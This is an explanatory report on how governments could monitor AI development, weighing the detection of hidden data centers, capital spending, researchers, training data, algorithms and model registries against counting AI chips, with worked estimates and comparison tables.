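Secret nuclear sites provide some evidence of how long a large facility can stay hidden. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, about two years after construction began. Its plant at Fordow, inside a mountain, became public in 2009, after roughly three years, though Western intelligence agencies had known of it earlier. Syria began building a reactor in the desert around 2001, and Israel identified it only in 2007, after obtaining photographs taken inside. Satellites had passed over the building for years, but its outer walls hid the reactor's shape. These cases, which include only sites that were eventually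 found, suggest a delay of two to six years, longer than most AI data centers take to build.

Human sources helped in some of these cases, and they may be the best hope of finding AI data centers too. A site with 100,000 chips needs construction crews, electricians, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart rate intelligence from human sources as highly feasible and available within a year. It becomes less reliable at smaller sites, which need fewer people.

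Finding a site also doesn't show what it is for. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticises the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. It warns that if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a dangerous project and attack it. It also warns that the United States might miss a breakthrough that needed little new hardware. Monitors who pass on a satellite image should therefore say how confident they are about the building's purpose, as well as its size.

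### Small, shared and ordinary data centers

Several small sites are harder to find than one large site with the same number of chips. If Scher and Thiergart's 5,000-chip sites used H100s, each would need 9 to 10 megawatts of capacity including cooling, which is about the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. A site with the same total computing speed from B300s would need only 5 or 6 megawatts. Monitors would have to rely more on chip records and informants to find such small sites, though finding one might lead them to the others.

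Building a data center inside an existing facility avoids most of the visible construction. The first Colossus data center occupies a former appliance factory, and xAI says it had the first chips running in 122 days. Analysts would then have about four months to notice new cooling and power equipment at a site where electricity use was already expected. Bitcoin mines and heavy industrial sites offer similar cover.

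Nuclear monitoring offers international inspectors a partial answer called design information verification, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans to check for undeclared rooms. Power meters could help at sites where operators have declared their chips. If an operator declares 20,000 B300s, which should need about 44 megawatts of IT power, but the meter shows 60, the extra 16 megawatts could supply about 7,200 more B300s. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes meters that could detect tampering and send their readings to inspectors.

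Analysts can also mistake data centers without AI chips for AI sites. Ordinary servers usually produce less heat for the same floor space, so cooling equipment helps to tell the two apart. At Horinger, Epoch AI counted two of the three construction zones as AI sites and left out the third because it had too little cooling. But Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips with no obvious fans outside, so an analyst who relied on cooling alone would miss them. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

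### Electricity compared with chips

Electricity is easier to monitor than chips at large sites in countries that refuse inspections. Unlike chips, a hundred megawatts of power can't be smuggled in, and a site can't store enough electricity for a three-month training run. The power line also supplies every chip in the building, including smuggled ones and those sold before any registry began. The largest sites are becoming easier to spot, because the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

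For almost every other purpose, tracking chips is easier than tracking power. AI draws tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, whereas the world generates about 3,500 gigawatts on average. A monitor who starts with electricity has to find the one percent or so that goes to AI, but the chips at the packaging plant are mostly AI chips. Power monitoring also misses chips in storage, and a government can't use it to work out how many H100-equivalents a site has without knowing something about the chips inside.

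A search for buildings also can't show how much it has missed. Epoch AI can say that its map covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity only because it has a separate estimate of how many chips companies have sold.

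## Whether other AI inputs are easier to monitor

Besides chips and electricity, AI developers need money, people, data and algorithms, and a government could try to monitor any of these instead. An input is easy to monitor if it is physical, can be counted, comes from few suppliers and has few uses besides AI. It is worth monitoring if changes in it give early warning, if developers can't easily replace it, and if the amount they have predicts how capable their AI will be.

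Sastry and colleagues rated compute, data, algorithms and talent as high, medium or low on the four properties that they think make compute governable. Compute scored high on all four. The other inputs never scored above medium, and each scored low at least once. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, the compute-intensive approach behind current AI, biases them towards finding compute important. They did not rate money, although large companies publish more about their spending than about their chips.

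### Money

Companies listed on a stock exchange regularly publish their capital spending, or capex, which is spending on lasting assets such as buildings and computers. They often publish a forecast too, so a planned expansion becomes public months before the chips arrive. But capex covers much more than AI. om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers’ AI Spend* (2026) notes that Amazon's $200 billion plan includes its satellite business, and that Alphabet attributed an increase in its plan to buying a data center company. According to Epoch AI, a large minority of Amazon's capex goes to warehouses and other retail buildings.

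Microsoft is an easier case because it buys most of its AI chips from Nvidia and gives a rough breakdown of its spending. Microsoft (2026) reported capital expenditure of $41 billion for April to June 2026. About two thirds went to short-lived assets, mainly processors. Microsoft doesn't publish the share spent on AI, so this estimate assumes that 70 percent of the equipment spending went to AI servers. Epoch AI estimates that racks with Nvidia's GB200 chips usually cost just under $50,000 per GPU, including networking.

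1. $41 billion × 2/3 = $27.3 billion for equipment
2. $27.3 billion × 70% = $19.1 billion for AI servers
3. $19.1 billion ÷ $50,000 = about 380,000 chips

At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 950,000 H100-equivalents in three months. Small changes in the assumptions have a large effect:

| AI share of equipment money | Cost per chip | Estimated chips |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $50,000 | 380,000 |
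| 50% | $50,000 | 270,000 |
| 85% | $50,000 | 460,000 |
| 50% | $65,000 | 210,000 |
| 85% | $40,000 | 580,000 |

The highest estimate is almost three times the lowest, a far wider range than Epoch AI gets from Nvidia's own accounts.

Microsoft also announced that it had added a gigawatt of data center capacity in the same quarter. If that figure includes cooling, the new capacity could power about 380,000 B300s, with none left for other hardware. The central estimate is therefore probably too high, unless some of the chips replaced older ones or were still waiting for power.

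Spending is a better check on hardware purchases over a whole year. Epoch AI sketched a model that starts from capital spending and estimates how much of Nvidia's data-center revenue comes from each buyer. For 2025, it attributes about 18 percent to Microsoft and 11 percent to Meta, compared with 21 and 13 percent based on analysts' estimates. Both results are about 15 percent lower than the estimates they were meant to test, which is close enough to catch a gross error.

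Changes in capex can be even more misleading than its level. In the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft spent $34.9 billion, roughly half of it on processors and related equipment, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). A year later it spent $45.2 billion, about three-quarters of it on short-lived assets, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*. Total capex rose by 30 percent, but equipment spending almost doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion. Some of the increase went to higher prices for memory and storage, so the number of chips probably grew by less.

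Other changes in spending have nothing to do with chips. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that Microsoft spent less than the $50 billion it had expected to spend that quarter because other companies delivered data center capacity late. Microsoft had also cut its forecast for 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion. According to CFO Dive, the cut came from a change in accounting for leases, and the company's plans stayed largely intact. A regulator could easily have mistaken the cut for a slowdown.

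Ranking the companies by capex also gives the wrong order for AI compute. Amazon spent the most in 2025, followed by Microsoft with about $110 billion and Google with about $90 billion. Yet Epoch AI finds that Google held the most AI compute at the end of that year. Google paid $12 billion to $13 billion for roughly two million of its own TPUs, or a little over $6,000 each, far less than Nvidia charges for a chip.

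Developers that rent their chips hardly appear in capex figures. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic don't own the vast majority of the compute they use. Outsiders therefore have to look for them in the accounts of their cloud providers. The value of Microsoft's signed but undelivered contracts grew by 84 percent in a year, to $678 billion, but by only 25 percent excluding OpenAI. The total a year earlier was about $368 billion, so all the other customers together can account for at most $461 billion now, which leaves more than $215 billion for OpenAI. The calculation doesn't show which chips OpenAI will use or when.

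A government project doesn't have to publish accounts. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, its secret effort to build an atomic bomb, and most members of Congress approved the money without knowing its purpose. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes monitoring large financial transactions among the methods that don't need the other country's cooperation. This method is most promising when a buyer has to pay foreign suppliers through international banks. A Chinese ministry that buys Huawei chips in yuan would leave little for foreign investigators to find.

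### People

So few people can design a leading AI model that a list of their names could conceivably be made. Researchers have tracked them through their publications, their employers and their moves between countries.

The think tank MacroPolo looked up where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had studied and where they worked. Between 2019 and 2022, the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent, while the share in China rose from 11 to 28 percent. This is a useful measure of where published research happens, but it excludes engineers who build large systems without writing papers, and it gives every author equal weight regardless of ability.

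Employment records cover more people. Stanford University's *AI Index* has used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many people with AI skills move between countries. However, LinkedIn users report their own skills. The data are also weakest for China, the country that most interests American officials, because LinkedIn closed its last service there in 2023.

Migration figures also omit people who never leave their country. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers credited on papers by DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. A company can therefore build a strong team without any migration that a foreign government would notice.

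None of these methods measures how good the researchers are. Sastry and colleagues consider talent hard to quantify and compare. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields. They also note that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how governments may track people, which is a stronger objection than any technical one.

A sudden halt in publication can still be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Without knowing anything about the project's money, factories or uranium, he correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin.

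The same inference is weaker for AI because withholding research has become normal. Sastry and colleagues contrast OpenAI's detailed paper on GPT-2 in 2019 with how little it disclosed about GPT-4 in 2023. Suppose that 10,000 people publish at the main AI conferences and that 15 percent of them stop in an ordinary year, mostly because they join companies or leave the field. If a secret project recruited 200 more, the number who stop would rise from 1,500 to 1,700, and that increase could be due to chance. It would be much more suspicious if 40 of the 60 specialists in one technique stopped publishing within six months and several moved to the same city.

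Even then, an analyst would know only where to look. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired dozens of researchers from its rivals for a new AI laboratory, and the press reported many of the moves within days. Outsiders could tell that Meta was planning a major effort, but not what it would build or whether it would succeed.

Headcount may also become a worse guide as AI systems take over more technical work. Microsoft reports that one in three pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, its code-sharing site, now involves an AI agent. If agents can replace some engineers, a developer needs more chips and fewer people for the same work.

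### Data

Training data is hard to monitor because copying it is nearly free. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem", because removing a file from its original website doesn't affect the copies people have already made. Thousands of developers can also use the same text at once, whereas a chip can do only one developer's calculations at a time. Even a regulator who knew about every important dataset would therefore not know who had it.

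FineWeb, a dataset that Hugging Face released in 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens of web text, as much as many large models learn from. It takes up about 44 terabytes, which fits on two large hard drives. Downloading it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about ten hours. A data center that trains a model on it would be far easier to find than the download.

Large-scale collection from the web is more visible, at least to the websites. Their logs record the address of each visiting program and the name it gives, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of sites, can see the same program visiting many of them. A collector can avoid detection by using a false name and many addresses, or by collecting slowly. It can also skip the websites and use Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of billions of pages.

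Licensing deals leave better evidence, because the seller often wants investors to know about them. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, and The Wall Street Journal valued OpenAI's deal with the publisher News Corp at up to $250 million over five years. Such deals show which material a developer values, but not whether it has used the material yet. They also don't reveal what developers copy without permission.

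Data that people are hired to produce is probably the easiest kind to monitor. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that labelling data, for example by marking which of two answers is better, was a $5 billion business in 2023, much of it in countries with low wages. Labelling companies have to advertise for workers, pay them and tell them what to do. If one of them suddenly hired hundreds of virologists, its job advertisements would be enough to show what a developer wanted its model to learn.

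Developers can replace some of this work with text generated by existing models. That makes data harder to track directly, but generating the text takes chips, so measuring compute would capture part of it.

### Algorithms

An algorithm here is a method for building or training a model. Nobody has to manufacture, ship or store it. It may be a few pages of mathematics or a hundred lines of code, and a researcher can remember the main idea and take it to a new employer.

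A hardware inspector would have had no warning of the transformer, the most important recent algorithmic advance. According to Sastry and colleagues, its inventors used amounts of data and compute similar to those available before. The design became public because Google let the eight researchers, most of whom worked there, publish it in 2017.

Developers publish only what they choose to share, often after they have used it. In its paper on the V3 model, DeepSeek explained in detail how it had kept its costs down, but a government that wanted to hide its progress would not release such a paper. Dafoe wrote in 2018 that basic AI research was still mostly open, but that this could change if governments or companies came to see AI as a strategic asset. This has largely happened at the leading American companies.

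Leaks from insiders can fill part of the gap. In November 2023, Reuters reported that people at OpenAI were excited and worried about a project called Q*, which could solve some mathematical problems. Reuters later linked the project to the work that led to o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024. The leak came ten months before that release, but readers could not tell from it how the method worked or whether it mattered. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months after o1, so the method was not exclusive to OpenAI for long.

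Governments can make it easier for insiders to speak by protecting whistleblowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the EU's AI Act, which extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report violations of the Act. With a developer's cooperation, inspectors could also use the methods suggested in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*: interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews. Reading the code would show inspectors exactly which methods the developer uses at that site, but not what researchers are testing elsewhere.

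### All inputs compared with compute

The physical inputs around the chip are easier to monitor than the four above. Monitors can use deliveries of high-bandwidth memory to estimate the maximum number of AI chips a country can produce, even if it refuses inspections. Electricity use helps them find large undeclared sites but not identify the chips inside. Tracking lithography machines shows where advanced chips could be made in future, but gives almost no indication of how many will be for AI.

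The table ranks all the inputs by how useful each would be to a monitor who could watch only one. The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Input | Physical | Countable | Few suppliers | Specific to AI | Warning | Can developers replace it? | Predicts capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Months | Only with slower hardware | Fairly well, if the user is known |
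| High-bandwidth memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Months before the chips | At a cost in speed | Only through chips |
| Electricity | Yes | At large sites | No | No | One to three years | No | Weakly |
| Lithography machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the newest type | No | Years | Partly, with older machines | Hardly |
| Money | No | At listed companies | No | Partly | Months | No, but governments can hide it | Weakly |
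| People | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Months to years | Partly, with AI agents | Weakly |
| Data | No | Hardly | No | No | Little | Partly, with output from models | Weakly |
| Algorithms | No | No | No | Yes | Usually none | Partly, with more compute | Strongly, if known |

AI chips are the easiest AI input to monitor, mainly because people can count them. Algorithms are the hardest because nobody can count them, even though they might be the best indicator of future capability.

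### Inputs that nobody can count

The ranking would matter less if capability came to depend mostly on algorithms. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, two years of progress equal a 225-fold increase in compute with the old methods, with a factor of 25 from more hardware and a factor of 9 from better methods. If methods improve sixfold a year, they account for a factor of 36, and a monitor who counts only chips misses more than half of the progress.

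That objection is serious for forecasting a particular ability from a chip count, but it is a weaker reason to monitor another input instead. Developers need chips to test new methods, and large training runs to get the full benefit of those methods, so a shortage of chips limits what a clever team can do.

A second, easier-to-overlook gap between chips and capability is that one laboratory's compute can grow at a different rate from the world's total. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. It explains that Google's chips, for instance, serve its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. If the world's stock grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year while one laboratory's share rises from 5 to 10 percent, that laboratory's compute grows by a factor of 6.6.

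To close this gap, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers use, whether owned or rented. The ranges involve some guesswork, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. World totals may become a better guide in a few years, because the leading laboratories might by then use a much larger share of all AI compute and be unable to keep growing faster than the supply.

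Compute is the best single input to monitor, but monitoring it shows what a developer could do with known methods, not what the developer has done. A low compute total is reassuring only as long as nobody finds a much better method.

### Watching finished models instead

A regulator concerned with what AI can do could test models directly. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that each country keep a confidential register of its most advanced models. Before releasing a model to the public, its developer would report the model's size, design, training data and compute, the results of safety tests, and plans to watch for problems after release. The developer would confirm or update the entry twice a year.

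Developers that failed to register would pay a fine based on their turnover. Companies that use advanced models would also have to check that those models were registered, so an unregistered model would be hard to sell. McKernon and colleagues compare this system with existing registers of medicines, medical devices and nuclear materials. When they wrote, governments had to rely on information that AI developers volunteered.

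The argument for testing models is strong where a developer wants customers. A test can reveal a dangerous ability in a small specialised model that no compute threshold would catch. Testing also keeps working when better methods make chip counts less informative.

Monitoring a trained model requires knowing that it exists. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models low on both detectability and quantifiability, worse than talent. Running one copy takes few chips, and thieves could copy even an unreleased model. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, but McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before public deployment. A secret military project would have no customers to check whether its model was registered.

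Watching for effects has a similar weakness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that forbidden uses of AI might show up in a country's economic, scientific or military results. But a laboratory that solved several unrelated problems in chemistry might have a powerful new model, or it might have hired better chemists. By the time the effects were clear, the model would already be in use, too late for a treaty meant to stop anyone from building it. Sastry and colleagues therefore expect any system to include rules on deployment, but argue that those rules can't prevent the most severe harms without rules on development.

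Regulators can judge a model they have access to better by monitoring the model itself than by monitoring its inputs, but counting compute is better for detecting that an unseen model may exist. For example, a cloud provider's records might show a run of more than 10^25 FLOP with no matching entry in the register, and officials could then ask the customer what it had trained.

Test results can also reveal errors in the declared compute. Suppose a developer declares 10^25 FLOP for a model that performs as well as rivals' six-month-old models trained with 10^26 FLOP. If methods improve threefold each year, half a year of progress explains a factor of about 1.7 and leaves a factor of nearly six unexplained. The developer may have used undeclared chips, found a better method, or trained on its rivals' output. Analysts debated much the same possibilities for DeepSeek-V3 in early 2025, after DeepSeek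 put the cost of the model's final training run below $6 million. DeepSeek's published methods made that figure more believable, though the figure excluded the cost of earlier research.

### Which inputs can check a compute count

Other inputs are more useful for checking a chip count than for replacing it. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips at CoreWeave from the company's published chip counts and power capacity. At typical rental prices, those chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. The match depends partly on the assumed prices and on how busy the chips were, but a fleet twice as large would be hard to reconcile with that revenue.

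Epoch AI has also used spending data to revise an estimate. It first assumed that Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue stayed at 11 percent in 2025. Given Meta's capital expenditure, this would have meant that Meta spent a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia chips during a boom in AI spending. Epoch AI thought that unlikely and raised the share to about 13 percent.

A price check can also expose a bad report. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for one site in Texas. At less than $50,000 each, the chips should cost around $20 billion. The $40 billion may include buildings or later chips, so dividing it by the price of a chip would give twice as many chips as the report described.

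These checks are not fully independent, because some of the same sales count as revenue for Nvidia and as capex for Microsoft. Comparing the two figures can show that an analyst has assigned chips to the wrong buyer, but neither figure includes chips that a government makes and keeps. Epoch AI also notes that companies don't disclose in their filings how much of their growth in assets is due to AI, so part of the comparison rests on an assumption.

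The best checks come from different people who record or reveal information for different reasons. A utility measures electricity to send a bill, a memory maker counts its deliveries to get paid, and an engineer may talk because of a bad conscience. Hiding chips from all three is much harder than falsifying one register. However, a government that owns the utility and can imprison the engineer may control all of these sources. The draft treaty on superintelligence therefore lets the United States and China use their own intelligence agencies as well as a joint inspectorate. It also includes a promise, taken from Cold War arms treaties, not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other remote sensing.

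For an ordinary company, the simplest check is to compare what it bought with what it has. Epoch AI cites an allegation that Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia. An inspector can use purchase records to work out how many chips to ask for, but not where any missing ones went.
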